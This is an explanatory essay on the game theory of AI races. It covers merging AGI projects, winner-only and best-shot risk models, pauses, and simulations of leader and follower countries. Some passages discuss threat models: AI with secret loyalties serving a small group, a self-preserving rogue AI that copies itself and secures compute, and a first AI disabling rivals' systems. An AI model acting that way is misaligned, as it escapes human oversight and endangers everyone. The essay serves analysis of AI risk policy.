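The most drastic way to reduce the number of projects is to merge them into one. This lowers the danger only if the merged project's risk is below the combined risk of the projects it replaces. Five independent projects with a 10% risk each have a combined risk of 41%. If their failures are half shared, the combined risk falls to 25%, and if they are fully shared, to 10%. The case for merging is therefore weaker when the projects' failures have more in common.

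In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar consider whether the West should merge its AGI projects or close all but the leading one. They treat the Western projects as essentially American. They tentatively answer no, mainly because a single project would hold too much power, but they call the question very uncertain.

One reader replied with an argument for a single project, based on the additive rule. The reader compares each attempt to build AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and dangerous AIs. The reader thinks humanity is easier to destroy than to protect, so one dangerous ball could be enough to destroy it, even if somebody else had drawn a safe one three months earlier. More projects mean more draws, and also more racing and less care, which puts more dangerous balls in the urn. The reader would prefer a single, tightly controlled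 process that inspects every ball and uses the safe AIs for safety research before anyone draws again.

This is a good argument for making fewer risky systems, but a merger might not reduce their number. One company can train many systems in succession. If a merged project used its combined computing power to build five systems, each with an independent 10% risk, the total risk would still be 41%. The merger would help only if the project built fewer dangerous systems or inspected them better.

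The urn also makes the draws look more independent than they may be. If nobody knows how many dangerous balls it holds, the first few draws reveal something about the rest, and the total risk is lower than if the draws were independent, as in the example where safety might be easy or hard. Each extra draw is also another chance to find a safe AI. One of the post's two authors thinks a single responsible laboratory could change the outcome for everyone, as under the best-shot rule, for example by finding a reliable way to make AI safe and sharing it.

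Another argument for a single project is the risk of theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without having built it. A thief needs to rob only one project and can choose the one with the worst protection, so several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. If a thief would have a 50% chance of robbing one merged project, three separate projects would each have to keep the chance to about 21% to be as secure overall. This assumes that the thief tries all three and that the attempts are independent.

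Davidson and Hadshar agree that weights would probably be harder to steal from a single project, since it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money and government help to do so, but they expect it to attract earlier and more serious attacks. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. They think the government could impose strict security on several companies instead. On balance, they expect a merger to do more to protect weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have more reason to try one.

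They are also unsure whether a merger would slow the race. A merger would end most of the competition among Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. But some of the competition between companies may be useful, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation might restrain the companies without a merger.

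A Western merger would still leave a rival in China. Pooling computing power might give the West a larger lead, which it could later use to go slowly. But China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, and it might be politically difficult to pause a project created to beat China. Suppose there are five Western projects and one Chinese project, each with an independent 10% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 47%. Merging the five Western projects leaves two projects and lowers the total to 19%. If the merger intensified competition between the two countries enough to raise each project's risk to 27%, the total would return to about 47%.

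Davidson and Hadshar's main objection to a single project is that a small group could use it to seize permanent control, perhaps by building secret loyalties into its AI, meaning hidden biases in favour of the group. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial need to give the public its best AI. It would also work more closely with the government. The project could have formal checks on its power, but its leaders might later find these easier to ignore than competitors.

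Having several projects does not guarantee that power stays divided. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress, in which the first project to build AGI could decide what happens next for the whole world. That project might hand power back to others, but only if it chose to. Davidson and Hadshar think governments could prevent one project from pulling so far ahead, for example by making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model. The rivals would then share any flaw in the models they bought.

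Whether a merger's safety benefit outweighs the danger of concentrating power depends largely on how likely an accident is. In the example with six projects, the merger lowers the risk of catastrophe by 28 percentage points. If a permanent dictatorship is equally bad, the merger is worthwhile unless it makes a dictatorship at least 28 points more likely. But if each project's risk is 1% instead of 10%, the merger lowers the total only from 5.9% to 2.0%, and a four-point increase in the chance of dictatorship would outweigh that. Davidson and Hadshar put the total risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and acknowledge that many people's estimates are higher. Someone who thinks disaster is much more likely could accept everything they say about power and still favour a merger.

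The number of projects may also fall even if nobody decides to merge them, because training the most advanced models is becoming more expensive. Some people therefore think a single project is inevitable and want to start designing a good one now. Davidson and Hadshar disagree, arguing that the market has room for a second project if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, and that competition law discourages monopolies.

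They think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and suggest some compromises. Several projects could continue but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable AI. Or one project could do only the first and most expensive stage of training, test the resulting model for safety, and then let many companies adapt it and sell access to it. The second arrangement would spread power more widely than a full merger and reduce separately trained base models to one. But if the tests missed a dangerous flaw in that model, every company's version could have it.

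## When only the first project to finish matters

Under the additive rule, a project that finishes second can still cause a catastrophe. Many models of AI races exclude this possibility by using the winner-only rule, which assumes that the first advanced AI will be powerful enough to determine the outcome for everyone. No later system can then do serious harm, however carelessly its makers built it.

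In the two-project example, this rule produced a prisoner's dilemma. Published models with a single winner also produce other games, partly because restraint means different things in different models and partly because one model does not apply the rule to the risk itself.

### Giving up safety to finish first

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, so restraint here means building carefully. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

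A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 30% safety, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, it chooses 60% safety. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it can take every precaution and still win.

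The second team never wins in this equilibrium, so its carelessness never harms anyone. The team makes the race dangerous only by forcing the leader to cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) keeps the winner-only rule and adds a promise by all the teams to give part of any winnings to good causes. A team then loses less when a rival wins, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If the teams value money given to good causes as highly as money they win themselves, a pledge of half the prize reduces an enmity of 1 to 0.5. The leader in the example would then raise its safety level from 30% to 60%.

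### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 4.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% |
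| Everybody's | 23% | 45% |

In the first row, all the teams choose the same safety level because they have no way to tell themselves apart. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s. The cut in safety does harm only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety. Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win and its cut in safety is therefore less likely to do harm.

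A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is careful if it is strong. The strongest team wins, so the winner can be reckless only if every team is weak. When every team's capability is public, a dangerous race requires only that the top two teams are close in capability, which happens more often than every team being weak.

The results have exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability, because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ still at 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

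In this model, the smallest lead in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, using a measure of decisiveness much like Polborn's. They find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In a less decisive race, close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and rivals who learn they are far apart can compete less hard.

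The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles but did not prove how many they had. The United States believed it was behind and quickly built more missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while the United States had 40. Proof of a large Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans, but the boast was false, so the Soviet Union had no lead to prove.

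### One winner, but a shared cost for racing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which exactly one of two countries develops AGI, so it looks like another winner-only model. Each country chooses between a baseline pace, which counts as restraint here, and a faster pace that gives less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half.

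If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c, even if the careful country finishes first and the accelerating one never builds AGI. So the risk follows the weakest-link rule, although the race has only one winner. This can make sense for some of the dangers that Abraham and colleagues include in c, such as instability between great powers, since an accelerated programme might provoke a crisis whether or not it succeeds. It makes less sense for an accident caused by the finished AGI.

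Suppose A is 40 more than B and x is 25%. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%, which is worth 10. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 10 and a stag hunt, as in the weakest-link example, for any c above 10.

The answer changes if the cost arises only when the winner has accelerated. A country that accelerates alone wins 75% of the time, so it adds 0.75c to the expected cost. If both have accelerated and one returns to the baseline pace, that country wins 25% of the time, which lowers the expected cost by 0.25c. Comparing each amount with 10 gives the boundaries in the last column.

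| Expected cost c | Game in the RAND model | Game if only the winner's choice counts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 to 13.3 | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 13.3 to 40 | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Above 40 | Stag hunt | Harmony |

A true winner-only rule makes mutual restraint slightly harder to sustain when a catastrophe would do moderate harm. When the harm would be very large, the rule gives each country a reason to be careful even if the other is not, because a careful country might win.

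Abraham and colleagues also consider development over many rounds, each with some chance of producing AGI. Until AGI arrives, the countries earn returns from less advanced AI. Suppose that c is 8, so accelerating alone brings a net gain of 2 when AGI arrives, and that in each earlier round a country earns 0.5 more if both keep to the baseline pace than if it accelerates alone. If each country must keep the same strategy until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below 20%. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain between countries that think AGI is close.

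### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues find four "strategic worlds" in their model of two states that can race or pause. A state values a safe victory at 1, and C is the cost of a catastrophe on the same scale. If C is 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe victory is good. A winner that has raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure that they base on surveys of experts, and a winner that has paused never does. The worlds differ in which outcomes are stable:

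- Preemption: both states race.
- Trust: both pause or both race, as in a stag hunt.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- Safe Harmony: both pause.

Their formulas show when each world occurs. In the table below, the winner takes the whole prize and uncertainty about the technology is low. The last column describes a frontrunner that would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

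| World | Two equally capable states | A frontrunner and a laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

In the formulas, the risk depends only on whether the winner raced or paused. When two equal states race, the risk is 15%. If one of them pauses, it still wins 18% of the time, so the risk falls only to 12%. A frontrunner that pauses while the laggard races still wins 62% of the time, which cuts the risk from 15% to 6%. So a frontrunner may pause alone at a much lower C than an equal rival would.

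More uncertainty about the technology also favours pausing, because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. If the uncertainty doubles, two equal states reach Trust when C is 0.8 and Safe Harmony when C is 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt and use the model to argue for a moratorium on superintelligence. But their formulas allow a pausing state to finish first, which a halted state could not do, so the formulas fit careful building better than a halt. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, a racing rival would be certain to finish first, with the same 15% risk. The pausing state would therefore give up its chance of victory without reducing the risk. Subversion and Safe Harmony would both disappear, leaving only Preemption and Trust.

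### How likely doom must be before neither side builds

Suppose restraint means not building superintelligence at all. If neither of two equal sides builds it, each gets 0. Winning is worth W, losing to a rival with a safe AI is worth −W, and doom is worth D, which is negative. The first AI to arrive causes doom with probability p, and nothing that arrives later matters.

A side that builds alone is certain to finish first, so its expected payoff is

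(1 − p)W − p|D|

Mutual restraint is stable if this is less than 0, which rearranges to

p > W ÷ (W + |D|)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable when the chance of doom is above 10%. The threshold is 1% if doom is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equally large. It does not depend on the value of losing, because neither side loses to the other when both refrain. So fear of a rival's victory cannot by itself make mutual restraint unstable.

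That fear matters if one side doubts the other will keep the agreement. Suppose W is 10, |D| is 90, and the chance of doom is 20%, twice the threshold.

| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

This game is a stag hunt. If B builds, A does better to build too, because the chance of doom is 20% whether or not A joins in, and building gives A an even chance of finishing first. A should refrain only if it thinks B is less than 56% likely to build. If the chance of doom were 5%, a side that built alone would expect to gain 5, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

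Each side applies the threshold using its own estimate of p and its own view of how bad doom would be. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning almost as highly as avoiding doom, and would prefer mutual restraint only if they put the risk close to 50% or higher. An agreement requires both sides' risk estimates to exceed their own thresholds, and each side must be able to check that the other is not building in secret.

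### What the first system would have to do

The winner-only rule is most convincing when the first AI is unsafe, because no later project can repair the damage if that AI destroys humanity. If people survive, other projects may still make things better or worse.

The rule needs more support when the first AI is safe. Armstrong and colleagues argue in a footnote that a careless team that gets a disastrous AI first has, by definition, won the race. That argument doesn't cover a reckless team that finishes a month after a safe one. The later team is harmless only if the first AI disables the later team's system or is so far ahead that this system can do no serious damage.

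A long lead makes this more plausible. If a rival is only weeks behind, the winner has only weeks to turn its advantage into protection for everyone. The winner must also be willing to act. Even a company whose AI reliably follows orders might have no legal right to interfere with a rival, and a government might decide that sabotaging another state's project could start a war. A thief could also copy the winning system and remove its safeguards.

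The danger may also begin before anyone finishes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a catastrophe can start at any laboratory, including those that will finish second and third, while AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists. This takes 18 months at full speed, and the baseline puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. The model assumes that the danger ends with this period because an AI still under human control then could help make its successors safe. It therefore still relies on the first highly advanced AI to remove the later danger.

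Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser of the race might go on to build its own superintelligence, which would change both the danger and the states' incentives. Suppose that in their model the loser always does this, the winner cannot prevent it, and each reckless system has an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both states race, the risk is then 28%. If the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, the risk is 15%, whoever finishes first. When only the winner's system counts, the same pause cuts the risk from 15% to 6%. Counting the loser's system therefore raises the overall risk, but it also means the frontrunner's pause reduces risk by 13 percentage points instead of 9.

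The same change can turn the stag hunt over building into harmony. If B builds and only the first AI matters, A removes no danger by refraining. But if the loser's AI can also cause doom, A's decision not to build means that there is one fewer dangerous system. Let r be the probability that the second AI causes doom after the first has proved safe. When B builds, A's restraint prevents doom with probability (1 − p)r, which is worth (1 − p)r|D|. By refraining, A also gives up its even chance of winning and is certain to lose if the first AI is safe, which costs (1 − p)W. Restraint is therefore the better reply to a rival that builds if

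r > W ÷ |D|

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, r must be above 11%. Suppose the second AI is as dangerous as the first unless a safe winner stops it. Then how high p must be for each side to refrain, whatever the other does, depends on the chance that a safe winner can stop the second AI.

| Chance that a safe winner stops a dangerous second AI | Refraining is always best if the chance of doom from one AI exceeds |
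|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 90% | No such level |

With no protection from the winner, the game is a stag hunt only when the risk is between 10% and 11%. Above that, neither side needs to trust the other. With a 90% chance of protection, the game is a stag hunt at every risk between 10% and 100%. Fear of losing now matters too. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, r would have to exceed 25%, rather than 11%, before neither side needed to trust the other.

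Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's, and find that this makes each state less careful. Suppose neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity and μ are both 1, and the race is highly decisive. If only the winner's safety counts, each state chooses a safety level of 50%. If both count equally, each chooses 25%, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Each state takes fewer precautions because, if it wins, it now gets only half the benefit of them.

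The two results differ because a weighted average divides a fixed total influence between the two states, while a second system that can fail on its own adds to the danger. The average might suit two states whose work contributes to one shared technology. Rival projects that each release a powerful AI are closer to separate systems that can each fail, unless the first AI can keep the others from doing harm.

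## When one safe project can protect everyone

Under the best-shot rule, any safe and capable project can protect everyone from the others, even if it finishes second. In the two-project example, a single careful project removed the whole 10% risk, however recklessly its rival behaved. To expect the same of a real AI project, one has to accept four premises:

- A project can build a highly capable AI that does not itself cause a catastrophe.
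- It can do so before a careless rival does irreversible harm.
- Its AI can contain the failures of other projects' AI.
- Rivals and governments will let it act.

### Who expects protection from a careful project

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic assumes that many actors can build powerful AI. He expects carefully directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But he rejects rushing to build a safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one. He wants Anthropic to publish safety methods that others can copy, and to make good practices an advantage in recruiting so that competitors adopt them too. This would make rivals less likely to fail, whereas the best-shot rule concerns protecting people after a rival has failed. Amodei has a commercial interest in concluding that a careful company should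 build powerful AI, and he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a more drastic form of protection, the "pivotal act". *AI regulation may be more important than AI* explains that the first aligned AI, meaning one that does what its makers intend, would stop anyone from ever building an unaligned one, perhaps by melting all the specialised chips that AI needs. The article observes that AI companies do not seem to be planning such an act, and concludes that their success in aligning an AI would not reduce the risk to human existence. It argues that only worldwide regulation of hardware or data would.

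That conclusion is too strong if protection can build up gradually. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes aligned AI as a possible protective "wrapper" around society. If aligned AI gave defenders a decisive advantage in the most important areas, the world would depend less on pauses and other agreements that are hard to reach.

Some people want a particular country to win for a different reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world would be at stake in the race to AGI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), one of his fears was lasting totalitarian rule. A democratic victory might prevent that but still leave everyone exposed to an accident.

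### Objections to each premise

Racing may make a safe AI harder to build. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI advances twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful if competition keeps a project from stopping when it gets a bad result.

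Supporters of fast development reply that safety researchers need advanced AI, both to study and to help with the research. Amodei makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), comparing safety work on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

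Even if safe AI is possible, the project that wins the race may not build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a country with a decisive advantage could use that advantage malevolently, or could fail to align its AI through lack of caution. It adds that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment.

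A project might also build a safe AI without getting far enough ahead to protect anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A project at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but might not be able to dominate one at level 29. Rivals can shorten a lead by training on the outputs of the leader's models or by stealing the models. AI companies generally rank at two or three on a five-level security scale, and stopping a determined, well-funded state requires level five. An intelligence explosion could still turn a small lead into a large one, a possibility Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open. Protection might also require a smaller lead than domination does, for example if the defender only has to fix software faster than a rogue AI can attack it.

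Attackers have a built-in advantage, however, because they need only one weak point, while a defender must secure many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI can also speed up offensive AI, since the same capabilities serve both. It cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. So a safe AI could protect well against cyberattacks but poorly against an engineered disease.

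Threats may not stop a rogue AI either. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence works only on an adversary that weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. A self-preserving AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power may do neither. A protector would then have to disable it physically or electronically, or prevent anyone from building it.

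Yudkowsky himself doubts that a modest intervention could achieve this. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* approvingly quotes his observation that nobody has named an act limited enough for an AI to carry out safely, yet powerful enough to stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. An AI that can find and disable every dangerous project on Earth is extremely dangerous if its makers make a mistake. This is a serious problem for the pivotal act, but less so for the "wrapper", in which many limited systems each do part of the work.

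Rivals may act against a protective project before it finishes. A government cannot easily distinguish an AI that will disable only dangerous systems from one that will disable its army. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to retaliate against any country that seeks a strategic monopoly through AI, and they propose cyberattacks to disable threatening projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add missile strikes on data centres and preventive war as possible responses. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* prefers that many institutions share the work of making the world safe, because a laboratory that planned to do it alone would alarm other laboratories and the world's armed forces, even if its intentions were good.

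### Building carefully and not building

Restraint can mean building carefully or staying out of the race. The difference matters most under the best-shot rule, because only a project that builds can protect the others. Suppose project B races, with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and careful building carries no risk. Project A then has three options, each with a different level of global risk.

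| What A does while B races | Additive rule | Best-shot rule |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 19% | 10% |
| Builds carefully | 10% | 0% |
| Does not build | 10% | 10% |

If A's careful building carried a 2% risk of its own, the total risk under the additive rule would be 11.8%, so A would do slightly more good by staying out. Under the best-shot rule, the total risk would be 2%, and staying out would raise it to 10%.

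In the table, B races whatever A does. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that many developers want to race and would not slow down even if the others did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that most of the danger remains if a rival races, but they think one side's choice can influence the other's. If A's decision not to build persuaded B to stop as well, the danger would disappear under either rule. Under the best-shot rule, A would need an 80% chance of persuading B for staying out to be as safe as building carefully with a 2% risk. Under the additive rule, staying out is safer even if it has no chance of persuading B.

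Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to pause AI research. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also favors a global halt over a national project that tries to win.

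### When a second builder makes the world safer

A careful new project adds little or no danger, so it is an easy case for the best-shot rule. Under that rule, a second project can reduce the risk even if it is no more careful than the first. Suppose two projects each have a 10% chance of failing, their failures are independent, and one success is enough to protect everyone. A catastrophe then happens only if both fail, so the second project cuts the risk from 10% to 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

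This is the strongest case for joining a race, and it reverses if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

| First builder | Second builder | Probability | If one success protects all | If one failure is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 81% | Safe | Safe |
| Succeeds | Fails | 9% | Safe | Catastrophe |
| Fails | Succeeds | 9% | Safe | Catastrophe |
| Fails | Fails | 1% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
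| **Total risk** | | | **1%** | **19%** |

The two rules disagree only about the 18% of cases in which one builder succeeds and the other fails. Let g be the chance that the success protects everyone from the failure. The total risk is then

1% + 18% × (1 − g)

This is below the 10% risk from a single builder if g is above 50%. The threshold is the same for any chance of failure, as long as it is equal for both builders. The second builder is then as likely to succeed when the first fails as to fail when the first succeeds, so adding it lowers the overall risk only if a success cancels a failure more than half the time.

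That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the safe project has an 80% chance of being ready in time, an 80% chance of being able to contain the other project's failure if it is ready, and an 80% chance that rivals let it act. Multiplying the three gives a g of 51%, which barely justifies a second builder.

Timing alone can keep g at 50%. If an unsafe AI causes a catastrophe as soon as it arrives, a safe one can prevent this only by arriving first, and two equally fast builders are each first half the time. The total risk is then 10% with or without the second builder, as in the winner-only models. The second builder lowers the risk only if it is more careful than the first builder, or if a safe AI that arrives late can sometimes stop a dangerous one already at work.

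A newcomer with a different chance of failure, c, lowers the total risk from 10% if

c ÷ (1 − c) < (1/9) × g ÷ (1 − g)

| Chance that a success cancels a failure (g) | The newcomer lowers the risk if its own chance of failure is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 50% |

If protection is very reliable, even a reckless newcomer helps. If it is unreliable, only an extremely careful one does.

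The newcomer may also make the first builder hurry. When g is 100%, joining still lowers the total risk as long as competition leaves each builder's chance of failure below 32%. When g is 75%, the limit drops to 17%, and when g is 50%, any increase in that chance makes joining harmful.

Shared flaws weaken the case in another way. If there is a 50% chance that the two builders succeed or fail together, adding the second builder cuts the risk only to 5.5%, even with perfect protection. Adding more builders could never bring the risk below 5%, because a shared flaw would make them all fail.

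A project deciding whether to join the race must also estimate how careful it is, and it has a motive to overestimate. The "saviour premium" depends on this estimate, and Tan notes that leaders of major AI laboratories have publicly justified racing by saying that their rivals are less safe. If five projects each join because they believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. Tan connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", a term from Bostrom and colleagues for the danger when each of several well-meaning actors can act on its own judgment.

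### Two endings for the same race

Whether a safe AI can end the danger from others matters just as much for a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan simulates the same policies under two assumptions about this. The simulation covers the same 18 months of full-speed development as Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, but with a leading country and a follower. This dangerous period ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, and it would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe if the leader were alone.

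At each moment, danger comes both from using a system and from training a more capable one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the usual rate lowers the danger by 64% at every later level of capability. Computing power doubles every six months, even while a country pauses.

The follower starts six months behind and advances by doing its own research and learning from the leader. At first, learning from the leader accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed.

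Either country can cause a catastrophe that harms both, so their risks add up while both remain dangerous. Under the first ending, the danger stops for both countries as soon as either reaches the final milestone, perhaps because its AI intervenes against dangerous systems elsewhere. Under the second, each country remains dangerous until it reaches that milestone itself.

| Policy | Global risk if the first arrival ends all danger | Global risk if each country's danger runs its course |
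|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Safety research continues in both pauses. A leader that pauses alone moves its capability research into safety, so its safety knowledge grows at about 2.2 times the usual rate under Gan's formulas. This pause cuts the global risk from 80% to 29% if the leader's own arrival then ends the race, but by only 5 percentage points if the follower's danger continues.

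Under the first ending, the follower's cooperation lowers the risk only slightly if the pause stays the same length. If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27%, 2 points lower than if the leader pauses alone. The main benefit of a mutual pause is that it can last longer. A leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead, but a mutual pause can last 24 or 36 months, and a 36-month pause lowers the risk to 2.3%.

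These percentages come from a scenario, not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the follower's six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and simply assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast. Gan also fixes the follower's programme in advance, so the follower cannot speed up or become more careful in response to the leader. If a lone leader's full-speed run carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the global risk from racing would be 28% under the first ending. If the dangerous stretch took 36 months instead of 18, the global risk would be 87% with racing and 26% with a 24-month mutual pause.

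The first ending only resembles the best-shot rule. Under a pure best-shot rule, only a safe project protects everyone, and it does so even if a careless one finishes first. In Gan's first ending, the first country to finish ends the danger, however careless it has been, provided neither country has caused a catastrophe by then. Both countries endanger everyone until one finishes, so finishing quickly has a safety benefit of its own, because it cuts short the rival's dangerous period.

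### When a safety rule makes the world less safe

One rule Gan tests caps the leader's monthly risk. When the risk would exceed the cap, the leader slows down just enough to stay within it and moves the freed computing power into safety research. Without the follower, this would lower the risk from 75% to 65%. When the follower is racing and the first arrival ends all danger, the cap raises the global risk from 80% to 97%.

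The ceiling does harm because of when it slows the leader. Danger is greatest near the end, so the leader slows down just before the finish, with a highly capable system already in use. The follower keeps advancing until it has almost caught up. Two very capable systems then endanger everyone for a long time, while neither country reaches the milestone that would end the danger. The follower accounts for 13 percentage points of the 80% risk in the full-speed race, compared with 47 points of the 97% risk under the ceiling.

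The ceiling is one of several policies that the leader could follow while the follower races.

| Leader's policy | Risk if the first arrival ends all danger | Risk if each danger runs its course |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Using older AI models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Full speed with more safety research | 57% | 99% |
| 5% of computing power on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
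| Slowest steady pace that keeps the lead, 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |

The choice of ending can change whether a policy helps. Requiring the leader to use older models for its research raises the risk by 7 points under the first ending but lowers it by 2 under the second. The choice can also reverse the ranking of policies. If the first arrival ends all danger, a 12-month pause is the leader's best option, with a risk of 29%, compared with 67% for the slowest steady pace. If each country's danger runs its course, the slow pace is better because its risk stays at 67% while the pause's rises to 94%. The slow pace has the same risk under both endings because the follower draws level just as the leader finishes, after about 47 months, so there is no later danger for the leader's arrival to prevent.

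### Protection through shared knowledge

Even if the leader's AI cannot contain the follower's, the leader can make the follower safer by sharing what it learns about safety. Gan tests this under the second ending, where the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes.

| Leader's policy | Follower learns half as fast about safety | Follower learns as fast as a full-speed leader | Follower learns half as fast and adopts half of the leader's progress |
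|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 12-month pause | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| 7.7% on capability research, 25% on safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

Pausing without sharing lowers the risk from 99% to 94%, and so does sharing without pausing. Doing both lowers it to 47%. The combination works better because a leader at full speed has little extra knowledge to share, and a leader that pauses in secret learns a great deal that never reaches the follower. During the pause, sharing makes the follower's safety knowledge grow about three times as fast as it would on its own.

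The simulation gives some support to Amodei's plan of publishing safety methods for other companies to copy, even if no AI can act as a protector. But it assumes that the follower uses what it learns and that the knowledge does not make its AI more capable. Sharing also achieves much less in the simulation if the leader continues at full speed.

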